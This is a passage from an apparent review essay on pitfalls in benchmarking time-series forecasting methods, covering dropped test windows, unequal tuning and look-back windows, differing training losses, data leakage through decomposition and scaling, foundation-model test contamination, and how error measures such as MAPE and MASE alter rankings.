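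The fault comes from the code released with Informer, which later researchers reused. According to *SparseTSF* (2024), which proposes a very small forecasting model, large batches improved results significantly on ETTh1 and ETTh2 but made little difference on other datasets. Those datasets have more test windows. ETTm2, for instance, has 11,185 because it covers the same four months at 15-minute intervals, and a batch size of 512 would discard only 433 of them, or 4 per cent.

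Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of sixteen forecasting projects in September 2026. Nine now score every window. Six still discard the last batch by default: RLinear, FreTS, Amplifier, PITS, TimeKAN and xPatch. RLinear's developers last changed their code in 2023, before reports of the fault appeared, but Amplifier's updated theirs in March 2026. The remaining project, S-Mamba, has the same setting but tests one window at a time, so it loses nothing. The audit concentrates on small, efficient models, so six in sixteen is not an estimate of how common the fault is across the field.

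xPatch deliberately keeps the fault so that its results are comparable with the published baselines, and it points readers to separate results without the fault. This choice is understandable, since a researcher who corrects the fault but copies old figures for rival methods puts the new method at a disadvantage. The retained fault is also an example of the inherited flaws that Hewamalage and colleagues warned about.

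### Windows and settings that suit one method

An unsuitable look-back window can weaken a baseline considerably. On the Weather data, the usual window of 96 steps covers 16 hours, less than one daily cycle. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) collected published MSEs for DLinear on these data from several papers, at a horizon of 96 steps. These were about 0.196 with uniform settings for all models and 0.176 with tuned settings. Their own run with uniform settings gave 0.198, which a 40-trial search that included windows from 96 to 512 steps reduced by 15 per cent to 0.168.

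The paper that introduced DLinear had warned that the model underfits with input windows shorter than 336 steps. The TimesNet paper nevertheless set the window to 96 steps for all models by default, to make the comparison fair. Brigato and colleagues conclude that such attempts at fairness put baselines "at a known disadvantage".

SparseTSF's errors on the Traffic data, which Ait Yahia and colleagues reproduce, fall as the window gets longer. The MSE is 0.635 with a window of 96 hours, 0.467 with 192, 0.429 with 336 and 0.405 with 720. By far the largest drop comes between 96 and 192 hours, where the window first covers a full week, which may be why the window matters so much. But the longest window is not always the best, since CycleNet-Linear did better on ETTh1 with 336 hours than with 720.

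Tuning other settings cannot make up for a window that is much too short. In *When Does Retrieval Help Time-Series Forecasting?* (2026), a search over learning rates and model sizes lowered the errors of PatchTST and iTransformer by 3 to 32 per cent with a window of only 12 steps. Both still did 12 to 54 per cent worse than a simple method based on the length of the cycle.

Comparing networks at a single lookback window can also affect which one appears best. In *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets*, Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues (2025) found that, on the Weather data, Crossformer had a lower error than TimeMixer with a window of 96 steps but a higher one with 336. They then tuned the window and other settings of six models on seven standard datasets, with 20 trials for each combination of model, dataset and horizon. Models that treat each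 variable separately did best with 96 steps in only 11 per cent of cases, and tended to do best with 336 or 720. Models that combine variables did best with 96 or 192 steps in 55 per cent of cases. Comparing all models at 96 steps therefore tends to favour those that combine variables.

In this tuned comparison, PatchTST, which treats variables separately, had the best average rank. The ranking calls for some caution because Abdelmalak and colleagues copied PatchTST's figures for Electricity and Traffic from the TimeMixer paper, and these account for two of its three first places. The evidence that the best window differs between models is stronger. Abdelmalak and colleagues also cite a clear case of unequal treatment, a paper by Tong and Yuan that varied the window for its own method but kept it at 96 for the baselines.

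The size of a network and its learning rate (how far each training step changes the weights) raise the same problem. *CometNet* (2025), which proposes another network, includes a grid search over the settings of the models it is compared with. With layers 512 units wide, iTransformer had a lower MSE than PatchMLP (0.601 against 0.657), but with 1,024 units PatchMLP had the lower MSE (0.591 against 0.631). TimeMixer++ had an MSE of 0.474 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 0.726 at 0.005. CometNet had the lowest MSE at every setting, so its lead does not depend on a badly chosen common value, but the ranking of the other models changes with the value chosen.

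Simple baselines benefit from tuning too. In *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts that take interventions into account, minimal tuning raised the skill of regression models relative to a naive baseline by 7 to 9 percentage points. The gain is probably overstated because the researchers selected the tuned versions on the test data, which is why they do not count them as valid baselines.

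### Training on different losses

Most forecasting networks use squared error as their loss, the quantity that training minimises. A new method trained on absolute error learns to predict the median rather than the mean, which gives it an advantage on the MAE that has nothing to do with its architecture.

Training a network on absolute error often lowers its MSE as well as its MAE. *CMamba* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained its network on absolute error, but its main table compares that network with rivals trained on squared error. Most of the rivals' results came from an earlier paper. CMamba came first in 13 of 14 combinations of dataset and measure.

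In an appendix, they retrained CMamba and four rivals with each loss on four datasets, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the loss from that of the network. Switching from squared to absolute error improved 37 of 40 results, including most of the MSEs. They suggest that absolute error is less sensitive to outliers and that squared error gives too weak a training signal when errors are small. Each cell in the table gives CMamba's MSE, followed by the lowest MSE among the four rivals.

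| Dataset | Main table (CMamba on absolute error, rivals on squared error) | All on squared error | All on absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 0.273 / 0.278 | 0.278 / 0.278 | 0.273 / 0.274 |
| ETTh2 | 0.368 / 0.381 | 0.380 / 0.381 | 0.368 / 0.363 |
| Electricity | 0.169 / 0.178 | 0.172 / 0.178 | 0.169 / 0.175 |
| Weather | 0.237 / 0.240 | 0.240 / 0.240 | 0.237 / 0.236 |

Most of CMamba's lead on datasets other than Electricity came from the loss it was trained on. When all five networks train on absolute error, CMamba loses its lead on ETTh2 to PatchTST and its lead on Weather to ModernTCN, a convolutional network. On ETTm2 its lead shrinks to 0.001. On the MAE, its leads shrink from between 0.006 and 0.013 to between 0 and 0.004. Zeng and colleagues correctly point out that CMamba still has the best average under either loss, but this is due in large part to Electricity, the only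 dataset where it has a clear advantage.

Other work supports the view that the loss can matter as much as the network. *Time-o1* (2025) changed only the loss of existing models and reports gains comparable to or larger than those from new architectures. Some models are still trained on absolute error, including *STeP-TS* (October 2026), which trains on MAE and reports both MSE and MAE. Readers comparing such scores need to know which loss each competing model was trained with.

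### Hidden parameters and extra inputs

Moretti, Marisca and colleagues argue in *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (ICML, 2026) that researchers often credit an architecture with gains that come from less visible choices. To test this, they added or removed one feature at a time on four datasets: Electricity, Weather, Traffic and Solar, which records the output of 137 solar plants. They forecast 96 steps ahead and averaged each result over three runs.

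Moretti and colleagues began with parameters that belong to a single series. A network may apply the same weights to every series in a dataset, or it may also learn a few extra numbers for each one, for example to adapt to each electricity customer's habits. TimeMixer has such parameters in its normalisation step, while iTransformer normally has none. Moretti and colleagues note that papers often don't discuss this kind of choice, so readers have to find it in the code. They removed the parameters from TimeMixer and added similar ones to iTransformer. The table shows the MSEs.

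| Dataset | TimeMixer with | TimeMixer without | iTransformer with | iTransformer without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.151 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.154 |
| Weather | 0.164 | 0.178 | 0.154 | 0.170 |
| Traffic | 0.464 | 0.463 | 0.435 | 0.409 |
| Solar | 0.366 | 0.367 | 0.189 | 0.197 |

In their usual forms, TimeMixer has the parameters and iTransformer does not, so TimeMixer has the lower error on Electricity (0.151 to 0.154) and Weather (0.164 to 0.170). When both models have the parameters or both lack them, iTransformer has the lower error on both datasets. TimeMixer's lead is real as a comparison of the two finished programs, but it is not due to TimeMixer's architecture. The parameters do not always help, and on Traffic they raised iTransformer's error by 6 per cent.

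Calendar information, such as the hour of the day, had effects of similar size. The original versions of PatchTST, DLinear and Crossformer do not use it, while iTransformer does. On Traffic, adding it lowered PatchTST's MSE from 0.383 to 0.355, and removing it raised iTransformer's from 0.409 to 0.444. It made little difference to Crossformer, and it made DLinear slightly worse on Weather.

Moretti and colleagues conclude that such details "can have a greater impact than adopting specific sequence modeling layers", the parts of a network that process the past values. To check this, they tuned the well-known networks and several deliberately simple ones and gave them all the same inputs. On Electricity, a plain multilayer perceptron had an MSE of 0.129, the same as TimeMixer, and PatchTST had 0.125. This gap of 0.004 is small compared with the 0.029 by which TimeMixer's MSE rose without its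 per-series parameters. The comparison is only rough, because the networks had a window of 336 steps in this test and 96 in the earlier one.

They also replaced iTransformer's distinctive feature, the part that relates the variables to one another, with a simple layer that treats each variable separately. The MSE changed by at most 0.003 on three datasets and fell from 0.208 to 0.194 on Solar.

Architecture still mattered in some cases. On Traffic, PatchTST's MSE was 0.345, compared with 0.362 for the best simple network, a gap several times larger than the variation between runs. The experiments therefore support the claim that hidden details can outweigh the architecture, but not that they always do.

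### Equal settings or an equal search

Researchers can reasonably defend giving every method the same settings. Doing so prevents an author from tuning a favoured method more carefully than the others, and it saves a lot of computing. It also seems to isolate the effect of the architecture, since nothing else differs.

A setting can suit one method and make another much less accurate. On Weather at 96 steps, iTransformer's published MSE with a window of 96 is 0.174, 11 per cent below DLinear's 0.196. When Zeng and colleagues searched for iTransformer's best window, its MSE fell to 0.162. DLinear scored 0.168 when Brigato and colleagues tuned it, which leaves iTransformer only about 4 per cent ahead. Most of its original advantage came from a window that suited DLinear badly.

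When a paper claims that its method forecasts better than existing ones, equal treatment should therefore mean an equal tuning budget. The researcher runs the same number of trials for each method, over a range that includes the settings its developers recommend, and uses the validation data to choose among the settings tried. *MixBench-TS* (2026) follows this approach. It gives every model 20 trials on every dataset, includes look-back windows in the search and uses squared error as the loss throughout. *Adaptive Patching Is Harder Than It Looks For Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) applies the same principle to a narrower comparison. It pairs networks that divide the window into segments of varying length with counterparts that use one fixed length, and selects the settings of both independently on validation data.

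An equal number of trials does not guarantee that every method is well tuned. Abdelmalak and colleagues gave DLinear the same 20 trials as the other methods, yet they report an MSE of 0.374 for it on Weather at 96 steps. This is about twice the figure in other papers and far above the 0.210 they report for DLinear at the longer horizon of 192 steps, so it is probably a failed run or a misprint. With a normal value, DLinear's average on Weather would rank fourth of the ten model variants instead of ninth. Researchers can guard against such errors by comparing each baseline with its best published result, as Brigato and colleagues did on the common datasets, and investigating any that falls well short.

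Trials can also differ in computing time, and a time limit is of little use unless the software enforces it. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) gives an example from outside forecasting, in an audit of programs that select and tune machine-learning models automatically. In a test with a nominal limit of 60 seconds, the audited program, ORCETRA, won 57 per cent of 513 comparisons. It won 44 per cent of the 63 in which it used no more time than either of its two main rivals. Those 63 may have been easier or harder than the rest, so the drop is only a rough measure of the advantage of extra time.

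Whatever the budget, all methods should have the same test windows, the same information at the forecast origin, including calendar data, and the same choice of losses. The look-back window is partly information and partly a setting, so a sensible solution is to give every method access to the same length of history and let the search decide how much of it each one uses. Ait Yahia and colleagues recommend reporting results both at a common window and at each model's best one, so that readers can see how much the ranking depends on the window.

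A paper that credits its results to a particular component needs a stricter comparison. Moretti and colleagues recommend changing that component and keeping everything else fixed, including any per-series parameters. They also propose that papers include a short "forecasting model card" listing the window, the scaling, the extra inputs and any per-series parameters. The card would let a reviewer notice an unfair comparison without reading the code, though it would not make the comparison fair.

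## Forecasts that have used information from the future

A comparison of forecasting methods is invalid if one of them has used values from after the forecast origin, even if all of them had the same tuning budget and test windows. Data leakage means building a forecast with information that would not have been available at that origin. The accuracy gained from leakage is usually reproducible, but it disappears once the method has to forecast values that nobody has recorded yet.

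Leakage is a risk throughout machine learning, but it is easier to introduce in forecasting than in classification. A researcher can keep test photographs separate from the training data, whereas a forecast's inputs and answers come from the same time series. Tuesday's electricity use is the answer for a forecast made on Monday and an input for a forecast made on Wednesday. When an evaluation uses several origins, test values routinely move into the training data, and the program must not make any of them available too early. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this makes it impractical to keep the training code and the evaluation code apart, so outsiders often have to trust the software.

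### A perfect forecast of pure noise

Take a series of independent random values with a mean of zero and a variance of σ². The past does not help to predict the next value, so the best forecast is always zero, and its expected squared error is σ². Now suppose that a researcher first smooths the whole series, replacing each value with the average of itself and its two neighbours:

s_t = (y_{t−1} + y_t + y_{t+1}) / 3

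The researcher then splits the data and gives a model three inputs: the smoothed value at the forecast origin and the last two observations. Rearranging the formula gives

y_{t+1} = 3s_t − y_t − y_{t−1}

If the last two observations are 4 and −1 and the smoothed value is 2, the next value must be 3 × 2 − 4 − (−1) = 3. A linear regression would find the weights 3, −1 and −1 from a few training examples and then forecast the entire test period without error.

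Leakage can also produce more believable results than a perfect score, which would make most reviewers suspicious if the data were noisy. If the model receives only the latest smoothed value, its best forecast is that value, with an expected squared error of 2σ²/3. With the two latest smoothed values, the error falls to 2σ²/5. A paper could present either figure as a solid improvement, although the series is unpredictable.

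Hewamalage and colleagues advise researchers to split the data before they smooth or otherwise process it. This is not enough for a centred average, because even if the researcher smooths the test part on its own, each smoothed test value still includes the next test value. A trailing average avoids the problem because it uses only the current value and earlier ones.

### Decomposing a whole series

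Researchers in hydrology, energy and finance often decompose a series before they forecast it. Wavelet transforms, mode decomposition and singular spectrum analysis all separate a series into components that range from slow movements to rapid fluctuations. In a typical hybrid method, a model forecasts each component, and the sum of these forecasts is the forecast of the series.

The centred average is a very simple decomposition, with slow component s_t and fast component y_t − s_t. The two components add up to y_t, so a model that receives both for the last two time steps has enough information to calculate the next value. Practical decompositions are more complex, but they also use values from before and after each point. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for one wavelet method, in which each month's component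 is a weighted sum over earlier and later months.

Repeating a decomposition after a new observation arrives shows that the components depend on later values. Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, decomposed 791 months of runoff from a station on the Wei River in China, and then the same record with one more month. The extra month markedly changed the first component near the end of the record. A forecaster working in month 791 would have had only the first version. *Comparative study of rainfall prediction based on different decomposition methods of VMD* makes the same comparison with 227 and 228 months of rainfall in the city of Huai'an, and the components again differ.

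Many papers decompose the entire record and then divide the components into training and test parts. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform*, showed with two experiments and a derivation that this gives falsely low errors. Quilty and Adamowski (2018), in *Addressing the incorrect usage of wavelet-based hydrological and water resources forecasting models*, proposed a framework that removes the affected wavelet coefficients. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites fifteen works from various disciplines that decompose the entire record before dividing it, and *VMDNet* (2025), which proposes a method for electricity demand, calls the practice still prevalent.

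The hydrologists who examined whole-series decomposition agreed that it was wrong and published their objections in their field's own journals. A lack of agreement on a standard therefore explains little of these spurious results. Researchers either did not know of the rule against this method or did not apply it.

### How much accuracy the leak adds

*Multi-Horizon Probabilistic Wind Power Forecasting for Mountainous Wind Farms*, a study of a wind farm in Sichuan, measured the effect by training the same network twice on a 91-day record. The researchers decomposed the training, validation and test parts separately for one run of the experiment, and decomposed the whole record at once for the other. The table shows the normalised mean absolute error in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

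| Horizon | Parts decomposed separately | Whole record decomposed | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 2.689 | 1.950 | 27% |
| 1 hour | 5.263 | 2.723 | 48% |
| 4 hours | 8.804 | 7.074 | 20% |

The leak lowered the error in every run, by an average of 29.9 per cent over the three horizons. In the paper's main comparison, the new network outperformed the next-best model, a standard transformer, by only 4 per cent. A leak of this size could easily reverse a ranking, particularly when a paper compares a hybrid with a plain network that receives no decomposed inputs. However, the 29.9 per cent figure comes from a single site, and the two decompositions also differed in how many components they produced.

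Separate decomposition did not remove all the leakage, because the researchers still decomposed the 33-day test part as one block. To measure the effect, they cut the block into shorter windows and decomposed each on its own. Weekly windows left the average error unchanged, three-day windows raised it by 0.15 percentage points, and one-day windows raised it by 0.95. The researchers treat the last figure as an upper bound on the effect of the remaining leakage, since short windows also make the decomposition cruder. But for forecasts made during most of the day, a one-day window still contains the next four hours, so a method restricted to past values could do even worse. The paper describes its results as an offline best case.

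Correct decomposition is difficult because no values after the forecast origin are available. The method has to extrapolate, which makes the most recent part of each component the least reliable. A model trained on clean components from the middle of a record then has to forecast from distorted ones at the end. Zuo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Fang and colleagues that concluded that empirical mode decomposition was unsuitable for practical streamflow forecasting.

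*Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021) lists three remedies: extending the series with a simple forecast before decomposing it, decomposing only the look-back window, and decomposing the record again each time a new value arrives. *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) applied stepwise decomposition to the training targets as well as the inputs. At three water-level stations, this raised the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, a score that equals 1 for a perfect forecast, by 6.4, 28.8 and 7.0 per cent compared with an earlier stepwise method. Decomposition may therefore be useful when done properly, but a hybrid model's better score in a test that leaks future information is not evidence that it is.

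In finance, some researchers go further and smooth the test values themselves, so the reported error measures the distance to a smoothed curve rather than to actual prices. In the noise example, always predicting zero has an expected squared error of σ² against the raw series but only σ²/3 against the smoothed one. In *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, Sitaula and Opitz (2026) examined the effect on S&P 500 forecasts of smoothing the test values, leaving out the naive forecast and reporting only the best of several runs. They write that the three practices combined can make a forecast no better than the naive one appear to have 30 to 40 per cent less error. It is unclear how much whole-series wavelets have distorted the wider finance literature. *DSTNet* (2026) notes that the wavelet studies it reviewed do not say whether their transform uses only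 past values, and it does not estimate the resulting bias because that would mean rerunning each method.

### Scaling, features and late inputs

Scaling a series can leak future information in the same way as smoothing it. Suppose a researcher scales many sales series so that each runs from 0 to 1 over its whole record. A series whose highest value so far is 0.6 must reach 1 later, and a model trained on these series can learn to expect the rise. The long-horizon benchmark avoids this by scaling with the mean and standard deviation of the training part.

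Features (summary statistics of a series, such as the strength of its trend) cause leakage if the researcher computes them over the whole series. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend computing them from the training data and, where necessary, again for each input window, though they concede this can take a lot of computing.

Past values used as inputs can also leak information from the future if the program ignores the forecast horizon when it builds them. *An interpretable time series machine learning method*, a study of disease monitoring through wastewater, gives the example of a series with steps 1 to 10, where the last three form the test set. A forecaster predicting all three at step 7 does not yet know the value at step 8. But if the program fills in the previous values for every row, the row for step 9 contains the actual value from step 8, and the row for step 10 contains those from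 steps 8 and 9. The model then makes one-step forecasts, while the paper reports a three-step horizon.

An input can also be legitimate but arrive too late. Hewamalage and colleagues give the example of a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. If the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they see it only on the day it refers to, which makes it a same-day forecast.

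A model can also use information from the future when it learns from many series that cover different dates. If one series stops in 2007 and another in 2010, the training part of the longer series may include the financial crisis that the model is supposed to forecast in the shorter one. Hewamalage and colleagues consider this a minor problem in business, where the series usually cover the same dates. They warn that it can easily happen with data from the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions, whose series are not aligned.

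### Testing from one origin or several

A fixed-origin evaluation is the easiest to protect against leakage. Competition organisers often choose it because they can withhold all the test values. With a single series, however, it provides only one forecast for each step of the horizon.

A rolling origin provides more forecasts. In the opening household example, a one-day horizon with origins at days 7, 8 and 9 gives three tests instead of one. With an expanding window, the model trains on days 1–7, then 1–8, then 1–9. With a sliding window, it trains on days 1–7, 2–8 and 3–9. An expanding window suits short series because it keeps all the data. A sliding window can help a machine-learning model when old values no longer resemble new ones, but it makes little difference to exponential smoothing, which already gives old values very little weight.

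When the forecast origin moves forward, users of classical methods usually refit them, while users of neural networks more often keep the trained weights, supply the newer values as inputs and retrain only occasionally.

Errors can occur each time the forecast origin moves. With a horizon of three days, a training example is complete only when its last target value is known. At the end of day 7, the latest usable example therefore has days 5, 6 and 7 as its targets. A program that selects examples by their first target day would also include those for days 6–8 and 7–9. The model would then train on days 8 and 9, which it is about to forecast, and a results table would not show the mistake.

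### The dispute over random cross-validation

Random cross-validation seems to break the basic rule of forecasting, since the training data include values from after the test values. It can also split the data unhelpfully, for example by putting all the Sundays in the test set and leaving the model none to train on. Critics add that predicting a value with known values on both sides is filling a gap rather than forecasting.

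In 2018, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo established the exception for autoregressions on stationary series. Suppose that each value depends on the previous p values plus independent noise, and that the model includes at least those p lags. A good model can then predict everything about a held-out value except its noise. Because this noise is unrelated to the noise in any other value, training on later examples gives the model no unfair advantage.

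The argument fails if the model has too few lags, because its errors on neighbouring days are then correlated and cross-validation underestimates the forecast error. The Ljung–Box test can detect this correlation. The argument also applies only to one-step forecasts, in which each value is the target of a single example. It does not justify shuffling the examples in the long-horizon benchmark, where neighbouring examples share nearly all their targets.

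Cerqueira and co-authors were more cautious in 2020. They found that blocked cross-validation, which keeps neighbouring values together, worked best for autoregressive models on stationary series, and that tests in chronological order were the right choice for non-stationary ones. Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in those experiments, including a random forest, could not handle non-stationary data, so the choice of validation method could not have helped much. Bergmeir is an author of both the 2018 result and this objection. Hewamalage and colleagues still prefer a rolling origin, which also tests in chronological order, for non-stationary series, unless the forecaster can first remove the trend and seasonality to leave a stationary remainder.

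The dispute has little bearing on the spurious results in this field. It is mainly about how to choose a model's settings when data are scarce, and a researcher can still reserve the end of the series for the final test.

### Foundation models and familiar test data

Time-series foundation models complicate the final test as well. Their developers describe forecasts for series outside the pre-training collection as "zero-shot", meaning that the model was not trained on those series. Even if the evaluator handles the test data perfectly, the pre-training collection may have included them.

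*Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth et al., 2025) traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets. Only about 24 of these (6 per cent) had never been used to pre-train or fine-tune any of the models. A dataset of Australian electricity demand, for example, was used to pre-train Lag-Llama and Timer but as a zero-shot test for Chronos and TimesFM. Lag-Llama was also pre-trained on series from the ETT collection, which many papers use as a zero-shot test.

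Overlaps between pre-training and test data are hard to find because datasets circulate under several names and in altered forms. The Electricity dataset also appears as "ECL" and under a longer original name. Solar-power records from Alabama exist at several time resolutions in different collections, and Chronos was pre-trained on similar records from all US states. TiRex's and Toto's developers excluded the solar data as a precaution. TiRex's developers said it was hard to verify whether the versions were identical. Sundial's developers say they removed overlaps with their test data but do not list them. Meyer and colleagues found that an hourly traffic dataset appears to be in both TimesFM's pre-training data and its reported test.

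Specialists also disagree about what counts as an overlap. Some developers, including those of TiRex and TimesFM, treat hourly and daily versions of the same record as practically independent. Meyer and colleagues argue that they are dependent, because a model that recognises a trend or season at one resolution should also recognise it at the other. Their argument is persuasive, since a daily total is the sum of 24 hourly values. Researchers have no agreed rule for this, unlike for whole-series decomposition.

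### What contamination does to the scores

Measuring how much test data in the pre-training collection affects a model's results is harder than detecting that the data is there. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment by Aksu and co-authors, who trained the foundation model Moirai on a collection without their test data and compared it with the original Moirai, whose training data included a small part of that test data. The original's mean absolute percentage error was lower by an average of 8 percentage points at short horizons, 15 at medium horizons and 29 at long ones. The difference was 4 points for the smallest version of Moirai and 34 for the largest.

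Six of the 36 pairs of scores behind these averages duplicate other pairs in the same table, apparently through a copying error. Leaving out either set of duplicates gives averages of 7 or 8 points at short horizons, 11 or 17 at medium ones and 29 or 30 at long ones, so they still increase with the horizon. The original model was also less accurate on some of the contaminated data, including taxi records at the medium horizon. The two models were trained on different collections of data, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

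More recent evidence points to a smaller effect. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (November 2026) inserts copies of series into a model's training data and counts how many it takes to noticeably improve the model's forecasts of those series. The paper describes the effect in its setting as small but warns against treating this as a general rule, since in language models even a single copy of a test set lowers the measured error.

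### Related series and shared shocks

A model can benefit from future information without seeing the test series if it has seen related series from the same period. Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid after training only on other forms of transport, such as buses and trains. When the training data ended before the test period, the model's MAE was 439. When the other series continued through the test period, its MAE was 248, or 43 per cent lower. The experiment is close to the most favourable case for leakage, because nearly all the training series rose and fell with metro ridership.

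Meyer and colleagues then tested a case in which data from the future made up a smaller share of the training data. They trained a small transformer from scratch on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast the S&P 500 during the crash of early 2020. The stock data ended in December 2019 in one version and continued through 2020 in the other, where the additional year made up less than 1 per cent of all training values. Until the start of May, the model with the later data had an average MAE of about 190, compared with 217 for the other, but afterwards the two were level.

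The paper calls these results "unambiguous", which is too strong. The model with the later data did better in eight of ten runs, and its advantage ranged from minus 5 to 37 per cent. The experiment covers only one index and one crash. It makes leakage through shared shocks plausible in large foundation models but does not show how much that leakage has raised their published scores.

A larger study of financial data, *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found that later training data usually made forecasts worse. It used five foundation models with yearly versions, each version trained on data up to the end of a particular year. For every forecast of US stock returns, it compared the version whose training data ended just before the forecast year with versions whose data extended up to three years further. The version without future data was more accurate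 in 18 of 20 combinations of model and horizon. With training data from around the world instead of only US companies, the later versions did slightly better at the median.

Some algebra explains how extra information can do harm. Let e be the error of the forecast made without future data and r the amount by which the later version changes that forecast. The new squared error is

(e − r)² = e² − 2er + r²

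The average error therefore falls only if 2E[er] is greater than E[r²], which means the changes have to move the forecasts towards the actual values often enough to make up for their size. In Madrid they evidently did, because the bus and train data contained information about what was happening on the metro on the same days. The later versions of the financial models changed the forecasts substantially, but mostly in unhelpful ways. Chen and colleagues compared versions that the developers had trained independently, so their results also include differences unrelated to the extra years. The results still show that an overlap in time doesn't always inflate a score.

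A leaky test is still flawed when the model scores poorly, however, because nobody could have made the forecast at the time. Meyer and colleagues propose using only test data from after the latest date in the training data of any model in the comparison. Qiao and colleagues instead built their benchmark from fresh datasets, and *TSFMAudit* (2026) presents a method for checking models for contamination.

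Testing on newer data can also mislead, because the newer data may be easier or harder to forecast. In the benchmark used by *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, the series recorded after the models' release were easier to forecast than the older ones, and this difference was about twice as large as the effect the researchers wanted to measure. A contaminated model could therefore score better on the new data than on data it had already seen, and a careless reader would conclude that contamination did not matter. Running a naive or seasonal naive forecast on both sets would at least reveal the difference in difficulty.

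Test data can be too new to have leaked and still resemble what a model saw in pre-training. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) reports that models still benefit from this familiarity. A model that has learned from years of traffic records has a legitimate advantage in forecasting next month's traffic, but its accuracy there is weak evidence of how well it would forecast an unfamiliar kind of data. The same paper cites tests by Toner and co-authors on data from cloud-computing infrastructure, in which the seasonal naive forecast beat every foundation model at every horizon.

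## How the error measure and the averaging decide the winner

A comparison may have no single winner even when all methods have been tuned equally and none has used future data. To reduce thousands of errors to one number per method, the evaluator has to choose an error measure and a way to average over time steps, series and datasets, and each choice can change the ranking.

### The best forecast depends on the measure

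Suppose a shop sells either 1 or 9 units of a product each day, with equal chance, and nothing helps predict which. One forecaster always predicts 5, the mean, and another always predicts 1. The last measure in the table, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), divides each error by the actual value before averaging.

| Measure | Always predicting 5 | Always predicting 1 |
|---|---|---|
| MSE | 16 | 32 |
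| MAE | 4 | 4 |
| MAPE | 222% | 44% |

A shop sells one unit on half its days and nine on the others. Two forecasters know equally much about the shop, but one always predicts 5 and the other always predicts 1. The forecast of 5 misses by 4 units every day. The forecast of 1 is right on half the days and misses by 8 on the others, which gives the same MAE but twice the MSE. The MAPE favours the forecast of 1 because a miss of 4 units counts as 400 per cent on a day with one sale but only 44 per cent on a day with nine.

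The mean, which is 5 in the shop, has the lowest expected MSE. The median has the lowest expected MAE, but any number from 1 to 9 is a median here, so the two forecasts score the same. A percentage error is an absolute error weighted by 1/y, where y is the actual value. Gneiting (2009) shows in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that the best forecast under this measure is the median after each outcome's probability has been multiplied by 1/y and rescaled. In the shop, this changes the probabilities of 1 and 9 from 50 per cent each to 90 and 10 per cent, so the best forecast is 1. According to *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, choosing between methods by MAPE systematically selects those whose predictions are too low.

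Gneiting also simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three forecasters. The "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and predicted the true mean for each day. The "optimist" always predicted 5 and the "pessimist" always 0.05.

| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Mean error as a multiple of the actual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 |
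| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 |

The pessimist beat the statistician narrowly on absolute error and by a factor of 18 on percentage error. Percentage errors were huge for everyone because the asset's value was sometimes almost zero. The statistician lost because he predicted the mean, and lower forecasts score better on both measures. Using the same knowledge to predict each day's median would have cut his absolute error to 0.86. On percentage error, the best strategy was to predict practically zero, which gives an error of 100 per cent whatever happens. Gneiting concludes that evaluators must either announce the measure in advance or ask for a particular quantity, such as the mean.

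Papers that use the long-horizon benchmark usually report MSE and MAE for the same forecasts, although on skewed data no single forecast can minimise both. Hewamalage and colleagues cite Stephan Kolassa's view that each measure needs its own forecast. They think this is too strict when users need one forecast that does reasonably well on several measures. Kolassa's point still matters for comparing methods, since a model may lead on one measure only because it was trained for it.

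### Where percentage and scaled errors break down

MSE and MAE depend on the units of the data, so an evaluator who wants to compare errors across different kinds of series has to rescale them. Percentage errors divide by the values themselves. The symmetric version, sMAPE, adds the forecast to the denominator. With e_t for the error at step t, y_t for the actual value and ŷ_t for the forecast, the formulas are

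MAPE = (100/n) × Σ |e_t| / |y_t|

sMAPE = (200/n) × Σ |e_t| / (|y_t| + |ŷ_t|)

Scaled errors, which Hyndman and Koehler introduced in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, divide by the error of a simple forecast on the training data:

MASE = MAE / (training average of |y_t − y_{t−m}|)

RMSSE = √(MSE / (training average of (y_t − y_{t−m})²))

Here m is 1 for the naive forecast and the length of the season for the seasonal naive forecast. In the opening example, the household's use changed by an average of 2.67 kilowatt-hours from one day to the next over the first seven days. Dividing by 2.67 converts the naive forecast's MAE of 1.67 to a MASE of 0.63, and the three-day average's MAE of 2 to a MASE of 0.75.

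The next table shows where these measures fail, based mainly on the analysis by Hewamalage and colleagues.

| Measure | Zeros | Values near zero | Trends | Level shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | Undefined | Enormous errors | Usable | Usable |
| sMAPE | 200% for any forecast other than zero | Unstable | Usable | Usable |
| Error divided by the series' mean | Undefined if the mean is zero | Unstable if the mean is near zero | Misleading | Misleading |
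| MASE | Favours predicting zero if most values are zero | Usable | Usable | Misleading if the shift comes at the forecast origin |
| RMSSE | Usable unless the training values never change | Usable | Usable | Misleading if the shift comes at the forecast origin |

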